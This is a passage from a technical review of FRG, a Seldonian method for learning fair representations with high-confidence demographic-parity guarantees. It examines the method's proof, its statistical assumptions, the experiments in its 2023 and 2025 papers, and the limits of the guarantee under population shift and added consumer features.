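The proof takes only a few lines. Candidate selection uses D_c alone, so the candidate φ_c is already fixed when the test opens D_f. There are two cases:

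- If φ_c is ε-fair, FRG can't make an error, since both returning the model and returning NSF are acceptable.
- If φ_c is not ε-fair, then g(φ_c) > 0. FRG returns it only if U ≤ 0, which means that U lies below g(φ_c). U is an upper bound with confidence 1 − δ, so this happens with probability at most δ.

The probability of returning an unfair model is therefore at most δ for every possible D_c, and so at most δ overall. Luo and colleagues prove the same result by contradiction in both papers.

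The guarantee doesn't depend on how candidate selection works, as long as it doesn't use D_f. Poor selection produces more NSFs or less useful representations, but not more unfair releases. If the producer has used D_f to train the candidate, tune settings or choose among adversaries, the candidate is no longer independent of the test data, and the δ limit may fail. The interval must also be valid for the data at hand, and the quantity it bounds must cover the worst predictor, which in the 2025 version requires an optimal adversary.

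### What the t-test assumes

The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. This is nearly true with 817 pairs and an adversary that outputs both answers often, but it can be badly wrong when there are few pairs and the adversary almost always outputs the same answer.

Suppose there are only 30 pairs, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and the adversary predicts 1 for 7% of one group and 0% of the other. The true disparity is 0.07, so the model should fail. But there is an 11% chance (0.93³⁰) that the adversary predicts 0 for all 30 people sampled from the first group. Every difference is then zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the t-interval shrinks to a single point. The model passes in that case, so the probability of wrongly accepting it exceeds δ.

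FRG as published is quasi-Seldonian because it relies on an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true. This includes the 2023 version, despite its strict mutual-information limit. That version would also be hard to fix with Hoeffding's inequality, because the inequality requires estimates with a fixed range and one person's contribution to Ĩ₁ has no upper limit.

Luo and colleagues tried Hoeffding's inequality in 2025 and found it too conservative for their datasets. In defense of the t-test, they cite its wide use in biomedical research and the low failure rates that Thomas and colleagues observed with it. They mention alternatives, such as empirical Bernstein bounds, which account for the measured variance, but leave a comparison to later work.

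For yes-or-no answers, a producer could do better than either by computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for each group's rate, as FARE does. In the example with 52% and 50%, a 90% interval for each group gives an upper limit of about 0.070, so the candidate passes at ε = 0.08 without any assumption of normality. Part of the gain comes from using everyone in D_f, whereas pairing leaves out about 830 people from the larger group. The producer would still have to assume an optimal adversary.

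### The inflation factor α

Candidate selection checks its forecast against D_c thousands of times, and the model can come to fit the peculiarities of that data. The forecast is then too optimistic, and the candidate fails the real test. To counter this, the 2025 version multiplies the forecast by a factor α of at least 1. Luo and colleagues set α = 2 in their main experiments and found that it made little difference at ordinary settings. They also tried a very strict setting on Adult, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01:

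| α | Runs that returned a model | Average AUC | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0% | – | – |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.25 to 3.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With α up to 1.5, FRG returned no model. From 2.25 on, it always returned one, but the AUC was 0.50, so predictions from its representations were no better than chance. Only 1.75 and 2.0 gave representations that were at all predictive, and only slightly. A producer therefore can't take a high rate of returned models as a sign that α is well chosen.

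The formula in the 2025 paper doesn't explain these results. It defines the inflated forecast as Û = αU, where U already includes the subtraction of ε. Since α is positive, αU ≤ 0 exactly when U ≤ 0, so α doesn't change which models satisfy the constraint. It could still affect training by making λ react more strongly, but it doesn't add the safety margin that Luo and colleagues describe. The 2023 paper instead doubles the width of the confidence interval, which excludes models close to the limit. The jump from no solutions to nearly always finding one looks more like the effect of a tighter constraint. Anyone who runs FRG should check which version the public code uses.

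Overfitting is the only reason the papers give for inflating the forecast's margin, but the sizes of D_c and D_f are another. D_c is nine times as large as D_f, so an interval computed on all of it is only a third as wide. In the example with ε = 0.08, the test's margin is 0.041, so a candidate passes only if its measured disparity is at most 0.039. The margin on D_c is about 0.014, which allows a disparity of up to 0.066, and doubling that margin still allows 0.053. A candidate with a disparity of 0.053 on D_c would usually fail the test even without overfitting. The producer can avoid this mismatch by using the number of pairs in D_f to compute the forecast's margin.

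With α = 2, every candidate in the table passed at ε = 0.035. None could have passed if the adversary had answered "1" for about half of the people, because the margin at δ = 0.01 with 817 pairs would have been 0.064. The adversary's outputs may have hardly varied, as happens when it guesses the more common gender for almost everyone or reports probabilities that are all close to the base rate. Alternatively, the test may have drawn more pairs than the smaller group has people, in which case the pairs were not independent and the interval was too narrow. A producer can check for both by recording the number of distinct pairs and the spread of the adversary's answers on D_f alongside the test result.

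## Judging the results and the reach of the guarantee

FRG rarely exceeded its limit in either paper's experiments, but these had too few runs to confirm a 90% success rate. Luo and colleagues could also measure only a handful of predictors, while the guarantee covers every predictor. The guarantee no longer holds if the population changes or if consumers combine the vectors with their own data.

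### The 2023 experiments

Luo and colleagues held out 20% of each dataset for evaluation and drew ten random datasets from the rest. They took training sets of six sizes from each of the ten, so every method had ten runs per size.

The paper tests the strict mutual-information limit only on the Adult census data, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. FRG always returned a model, and none of the ten runs at each training-set size exceeded the limit. This was an easy test because the strict limit keeps disparity near zero, but it also makes predictions poor. Even an ordinary variational autoencoder with no fairness constraint exceeded ε in more than 10% of runs only when it had less than 65% of the training data.

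The comparison with other methods used the adjusted limits, which carry no formal guarantee. Luo and colleagues set ε to 0.08 on Adult and the UTK-Face photographs. They compared FRG with L-MIFR, a plain autoencoder, ICVAE (which penalises Moyer and colleagues' bound on mutual information) and VFAE (which penalises statistical differences between the groups' vectors). FRG exceeded 0.08 in at most 10% of runs and usually returned a model, except with the smallest Adult training sets. On Adult, it had the highest AUC of the methods that stayed within the limit this often. The plain autoencoder predicted better but broke the limit more often, as did L-MIFR with the two largest training sets. On UTK-Face, some competitors occasionally had a higher AUC, but none reliably kept disparity below 0.08 when predicting both gender and age.

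To check whether the fairness test matters, Luo and colleagues ran an ablation on Adult that removed it and trained against the average of Ĩ₁ instead of an inflated upper bound. AUC rose slightly, but some of the resulting models exceeded ε. The ablated version exceeded the information limit of 0.32 nats exactly as often as the full version returned NSF, so adding the test back would have caught the same number of failures, and the inflated bound made no difference. The bound did seem to help with a limit of 0.30 and the smallest training sets, where the ablated version exceeded the limit more often than the full version returned NSF, probably because it had overfitted.

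None of these experiments included a predictor trained to recover the sensitive attribute, so they show how FRG's representations behave with ordinary downstream predictors but not with the worst-case one.

### The 2025 experiments

The 2025 paper added such predictors, which it calls adversarial tasks. Luo and colleagues ran each method 20 times per setting with δ = 0.1, on three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Tasks besides predicting that attribute | ε |
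|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 41,000 | Gender | Income | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Heritage Health | 55,000 | Gender | Charlson index, age over 50 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| California Income | 195,000 | Marital status, five groups | Income | 0.16 to 0.48 |

The Charlson index scores a patient's other illnesses. On every dataset, FRG kept disparity within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned a model in at least 90% of runs.

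Most of the six competitors did worse than FRG. L-MIFR, LAFTR (which uses adversarial training), FCRL (Gupta and colleagues' method) and CFAIR (which balances error rates across groups) could meet the limits on validation data but often exceeded them on test data for the same task. Their failure rates rose as ε shrank and were higher still on the adversarial tasks. ICVAE met the limits for income on Adult and for the Charlson index on Health, but failed more often on the adversarial tasks. FARE stayed within the limits throughout.

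Predicting age on the Health data tested transfer, because no method had seen age labels in training. L-MIFR, ICVAE and LAFTR exceeded the limit more often than they had for the Charlson index. FARE, LAFTR and CFAIR had the lowest AUC, perhaps because they had trained on Charlson labels and discarded information needed to predict age.

FRG offered the best balance between AUC and disparity on Adult, but FCRL, L-MIFR and CFAIR did better on some Health tasks, and CFAIR did better on California Income. However, these methods exceeded the limits on the adversarial tasks. Among the methods that reliably met the limits, FRG tended to have the highest AUC, especially at small ε.

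FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the ε that Luo and colleagues wanted, and the same certificate often had to be used for several values of ε. They conclude that FRG gives tighter bounds. But FARE's certificates are looser partly because they give a stronger guarantee, which assumes neither normality nor an optimal adversary.

### What 20 runs can show

Even a perfect record over 20 independent runs doesn't establish that the violation rate is below 10%. If the true rate were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no violations, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The same calculation for other results gives:

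| Violations observed | Highest true rate consistent with this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 20 | 14% |
| 1 of 20 | 22% |
| 2 of 20 | 28% |

An algorithm with two violations in 20 runs would still count as staying within ε "at least 90%" of the time. But an algorithm that failed in 20% of runs, twice what δ allows, would have about a 21% chance of producing two or fewer violations in 20 runs. To show a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, Luo and colleagues would have needed at least 29 independent runs without a violation.

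The runs also share data. If each 2025 run drew its training set afresh from the whole dataset, any two training sets had about 60% of their members in common. Overlap between the D_f sets matters more, because the errors that δ limits arise in the fairness test. Each D_f holds only 6% of the dataset, so two of them would share only about 6% of their members.

For the 2023 runs, Luo and colleagues drew the datasets with replacement, so copies of one person's record could end up in both D_c and D_f. If D_f was a tenth of the data, as in 2025, about 59% of its records in the full-size datasets also appeared in D_c. This overlap makes overfitting harder to detect in the fairness test. That should produce more violations on the separate evaluation data, so the duplication doesn't explain the low violation rates. Anyone repeating the experiment should still split the data before resampling.

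Measurement error adds to the uncertainty at small ε. The Adult test set has about 8,200 people, so the measured disparity of a predictor that gives half of them a positive prediction has a standard error of about 0.01. At ε = 0.04, this is enough to make some compliant models appear to violate the limit and to hide some real violations.

### Did tuning affect the comparison?

In both papers, Luo and colleagues chose FRG's settings using fairness-test data from extra datasets rather than each run's own D_f. But the extra datasets can't have been fully separate from a run's own data, because in the 2025 paper a training set contained 60% of all records, and a tuning dataset of the same size must share at least a third of its records with it. The candidates were therefore not strictly independent of the test data, though the effect is probably small, since a few step sizes and training lengths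 can carry little information about particular people.

The choice of settings for the competitors matters more. In 2025, Luo and colleagues trained each setting at least three times, looked for settings that met the limit on validation data, and broke ties by choosing the highest AUC. This favours settings that only just meet the limit, which will often exceed it on new data. FRG's test includes a safety margin that the competitors lacked.

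A fairer comparison would put every competitor's representation through FRG's fairness test and count how often it passed. The test can be applied to any representation because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the representation was trained. This comparison would show how much of FRG's advantage comes from its training method and how much from the test, which anyone could add to another method. Neither paper reports it.

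### Were the tasks hard enough?

The adversarial task on Adult may be a weak check, because a classifier that predicts the more likely group can miss a real disparity. With Adult's gender shares and a representation that has two equally common codes, the classifier would show no disparity until the worst predictor's disparity reached about 0.38, more than twice the largest ε that Luo and colleagues tried on Adult. On Health, where the groups make up 55% and 45%, this threshold is about 0.11. Real representations have more than two codes, however, and the task can detect larger leaks, since several competitors failed it.

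The evaluation includes few ordinary tasks, a common weakness in this field. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers mostly evaluate representations on the task used in training, even though the representations are meant for tasks not known in advance. A method could replace each vector with a single yes-or-no prediction for the training task and score just as well, but the result would be useless for anything else.

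To test this, Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark, TransFair, from Californian census data and the Heritage Health records. Each dataset has one training task and four others, some almost unrelated to it. The five methods they tested, including FARE and FCRL, all did reasonably well on closely related tasks and worse on unrelated ones. On the health data, classifiers trained on some supposedly fair representations showed greater disparity than one trained on the original records with no fairness constraint. Training FARE to reconstruct records instead of predicting a label helped on unrelated tasks but hurt on related ones. Some of these versions also had more than 200 leaves, and FARE generally can't compute a certificate with that many.

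Pouget and colleagues did not test FRG. FRG should be less prone to this problem, because its unsupervised version learns by reconstructing records, and on Adult and Health it did almost as well as the version trained with labels. But the two papers report only two tasks whose labels played no part in FRG's training or tuning: age on UTK-Face in 2023 and age on the Health data in 2025. The Health task is also related to the one used for tuning. In the benchmark's version of the Health data, an ordinary classifier for the Charlson index had a disparity of 0.36 between patients over and under 60. FRG's guarantee covers fairness on unknown tasks but not the usefulness of predictions, so a producer should try a few tasks that have little to do with the one used for tuning.

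No independent replication of FRG appears to have been published as of December 2026, so the evidence for its performance comes from its developers.

### When the population changes

FRG assumes that the people in D are independent draws from the population on which consumers will use the vectors. Luo and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds if the relation between records and labels changes, because disparity doesn't depend on labels. They leave changes in the sensitive attribute to future work, but the guarantee also holds if the share of women rises while the mix of people within each gender stays the same. Each group's rate of positive predictions is then unchanged, and so is the disparity.

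Changes within a group are the main danger. Suppose a predictor gives a positive prediction for half of all men and half of younger women, but for only 30% of older women. If 20% of each gender are older, women's overall rate is 46% and the disparity is 0.04. If that share rises to 60%, women's rate falls to 38% and the disparity becomes 0.12. A model that was fair at ε = 0.08 no longer is, although neither the model nor the predictor has changed. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example in which population changes in US states between 2014 and 2018 could increase the disparity of an income classifier trained on the earlier data.

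Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can be safe against every such change. For any predictor that doesn't give everyone the same answer, one can construct a population on which its disparity exceeds 0.9 by including only members of one group who get a yes and members of the other who get a no. They call the search for a generally fair representation "basically a futile effort".

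The theorem is consistent with FRG's guarantee. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable for a population the designer has access to, and FRG's guarantee doesn't cover other populations. Their proof also concerns fixed codes, whereas FRG's published encoder draws Z at random, so the figure of 0.9 need not apply. But the underlying conflict remains, because if a man and a woman receive clearly distinguishable vectors, a population of people like these two will have a high disparity.

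Their practical objection is stronger. Applicants differ between universities, bank branches and years, so a producer who serves many consumers can rarely count on a single population. One of their examples is less convincing. In it, the training data has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 and 37, and they treat the change in the ratio as a problem in itself. By their own definition of disparity, it is a problem only if the mix of people within the groups also changes.

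*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial remedy for classifiers. It extends the Seldonian safety test to cases where the shares of some demographic groups change but the mix of people within each group stays the same. Thomas co-authored both this paper and FRG. The method, Shifty, reweights the test data to match the future population. In the example above, each older woman would count three times (0.6/0.2) and each younger woman half (0.4/0.8), which gives the correct future rate of 38%. If the user knows only a range for each share, Shifty computes the upper bound for the worst combination within those ranges. In tests on Adult and on the Brazilian student records, existing methods, including the original Seldonian algorithms, sometimes exceeded their limits after a shift, while Shifty did not. With enough training data, Shifty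 was also as accurate as methods without guarantees.

If the producer knew the future shares, FRG could use the same weights, as long as the adversary also trained on reweighted data. Knowing only ranges for the shares would be harder, because each possible population may have a different worst predictor, and a single adversary might not cover them all. Large weights would also widen the test's margin of error.

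More recently, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) derived guarantees that hold across a range of group compositions, even when it is not known which one will occur. These guarantees apply to a single predictor, so they would help a consumer more than a producer.

### When consumers add their own data

The guarantee doesn't cover a consumer who uses other columns alongside Z, even if those columns look harmless. Suppose Z is a single bit and a lender has another bit, W. Each bit is 1 for half of the men and half of the women, so neither alone reveals anything about gender. But if the two bits are equal for every woman and different for every man, a rule that approves people with equal bits accepts all women and no men. Adding a feature can never lower the worst possible disparity, and Lechner and colleagues prove more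 generally that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair but maximally unfair when combined.

If the producer knows which columns a consumer will add, and has them for the people in D, it can give the adversary those columns along with Z. The fairness test then bounds the disparity of the adversary's predictions as usual. Otherwise the producer has to forbid consumers by contract from adding columns, or keep the vectors and run the consumers' predictors itself.

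### Other definitions of fairness

Some definitions of fairness don't require equal rates of positive predictions overall. Equal opportunity limits disparity only among people whose true label is positive, such as applicants who would repay a loan. Equalized odds also limits it among people whose true label is negative.

Luo and colleagues show how to extend FRG to equal opportunity and equalized odds. For equal opportunity, the producer runs the same procedure on people with Y = 1. For equalized odds, the producer runs it separately on each label, with an error probability of δ/2 for each, and returns the model only if it passes both tests. Halving δ is unnecessary, because a model that violates equalized odds must exceed ε for at least one label, and it can't be returned without passing the test for that label. Running both tests at the full δ therefore gives the same guarantee with a narrower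 margin.

The extension requires labels, which the producer doesn't have for unknown tasks, and its guarantee covers only the task those labels describe. It also needs more data. For example, if a quarter of each group would repay, the test for equal opportunity has a quarter as many pairs, which roughly doubles its margin of error.

Adding labels for more tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. Lechner and colleagues prove that if two tasks differ, and the groups' true success rates are unequal in at least one of them, no representation can both allow perfect predictions on each task and ensure that every predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly on both. A perfect predictor for one task can also be used for the other, where its errors may fall unevenly on the two groups. FRG tolerates a disparity of up to ε, so the theorem doesn't rule out an approximate version, but a producer who wants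 equalized odds for many tasks will have to give up some accuracy.
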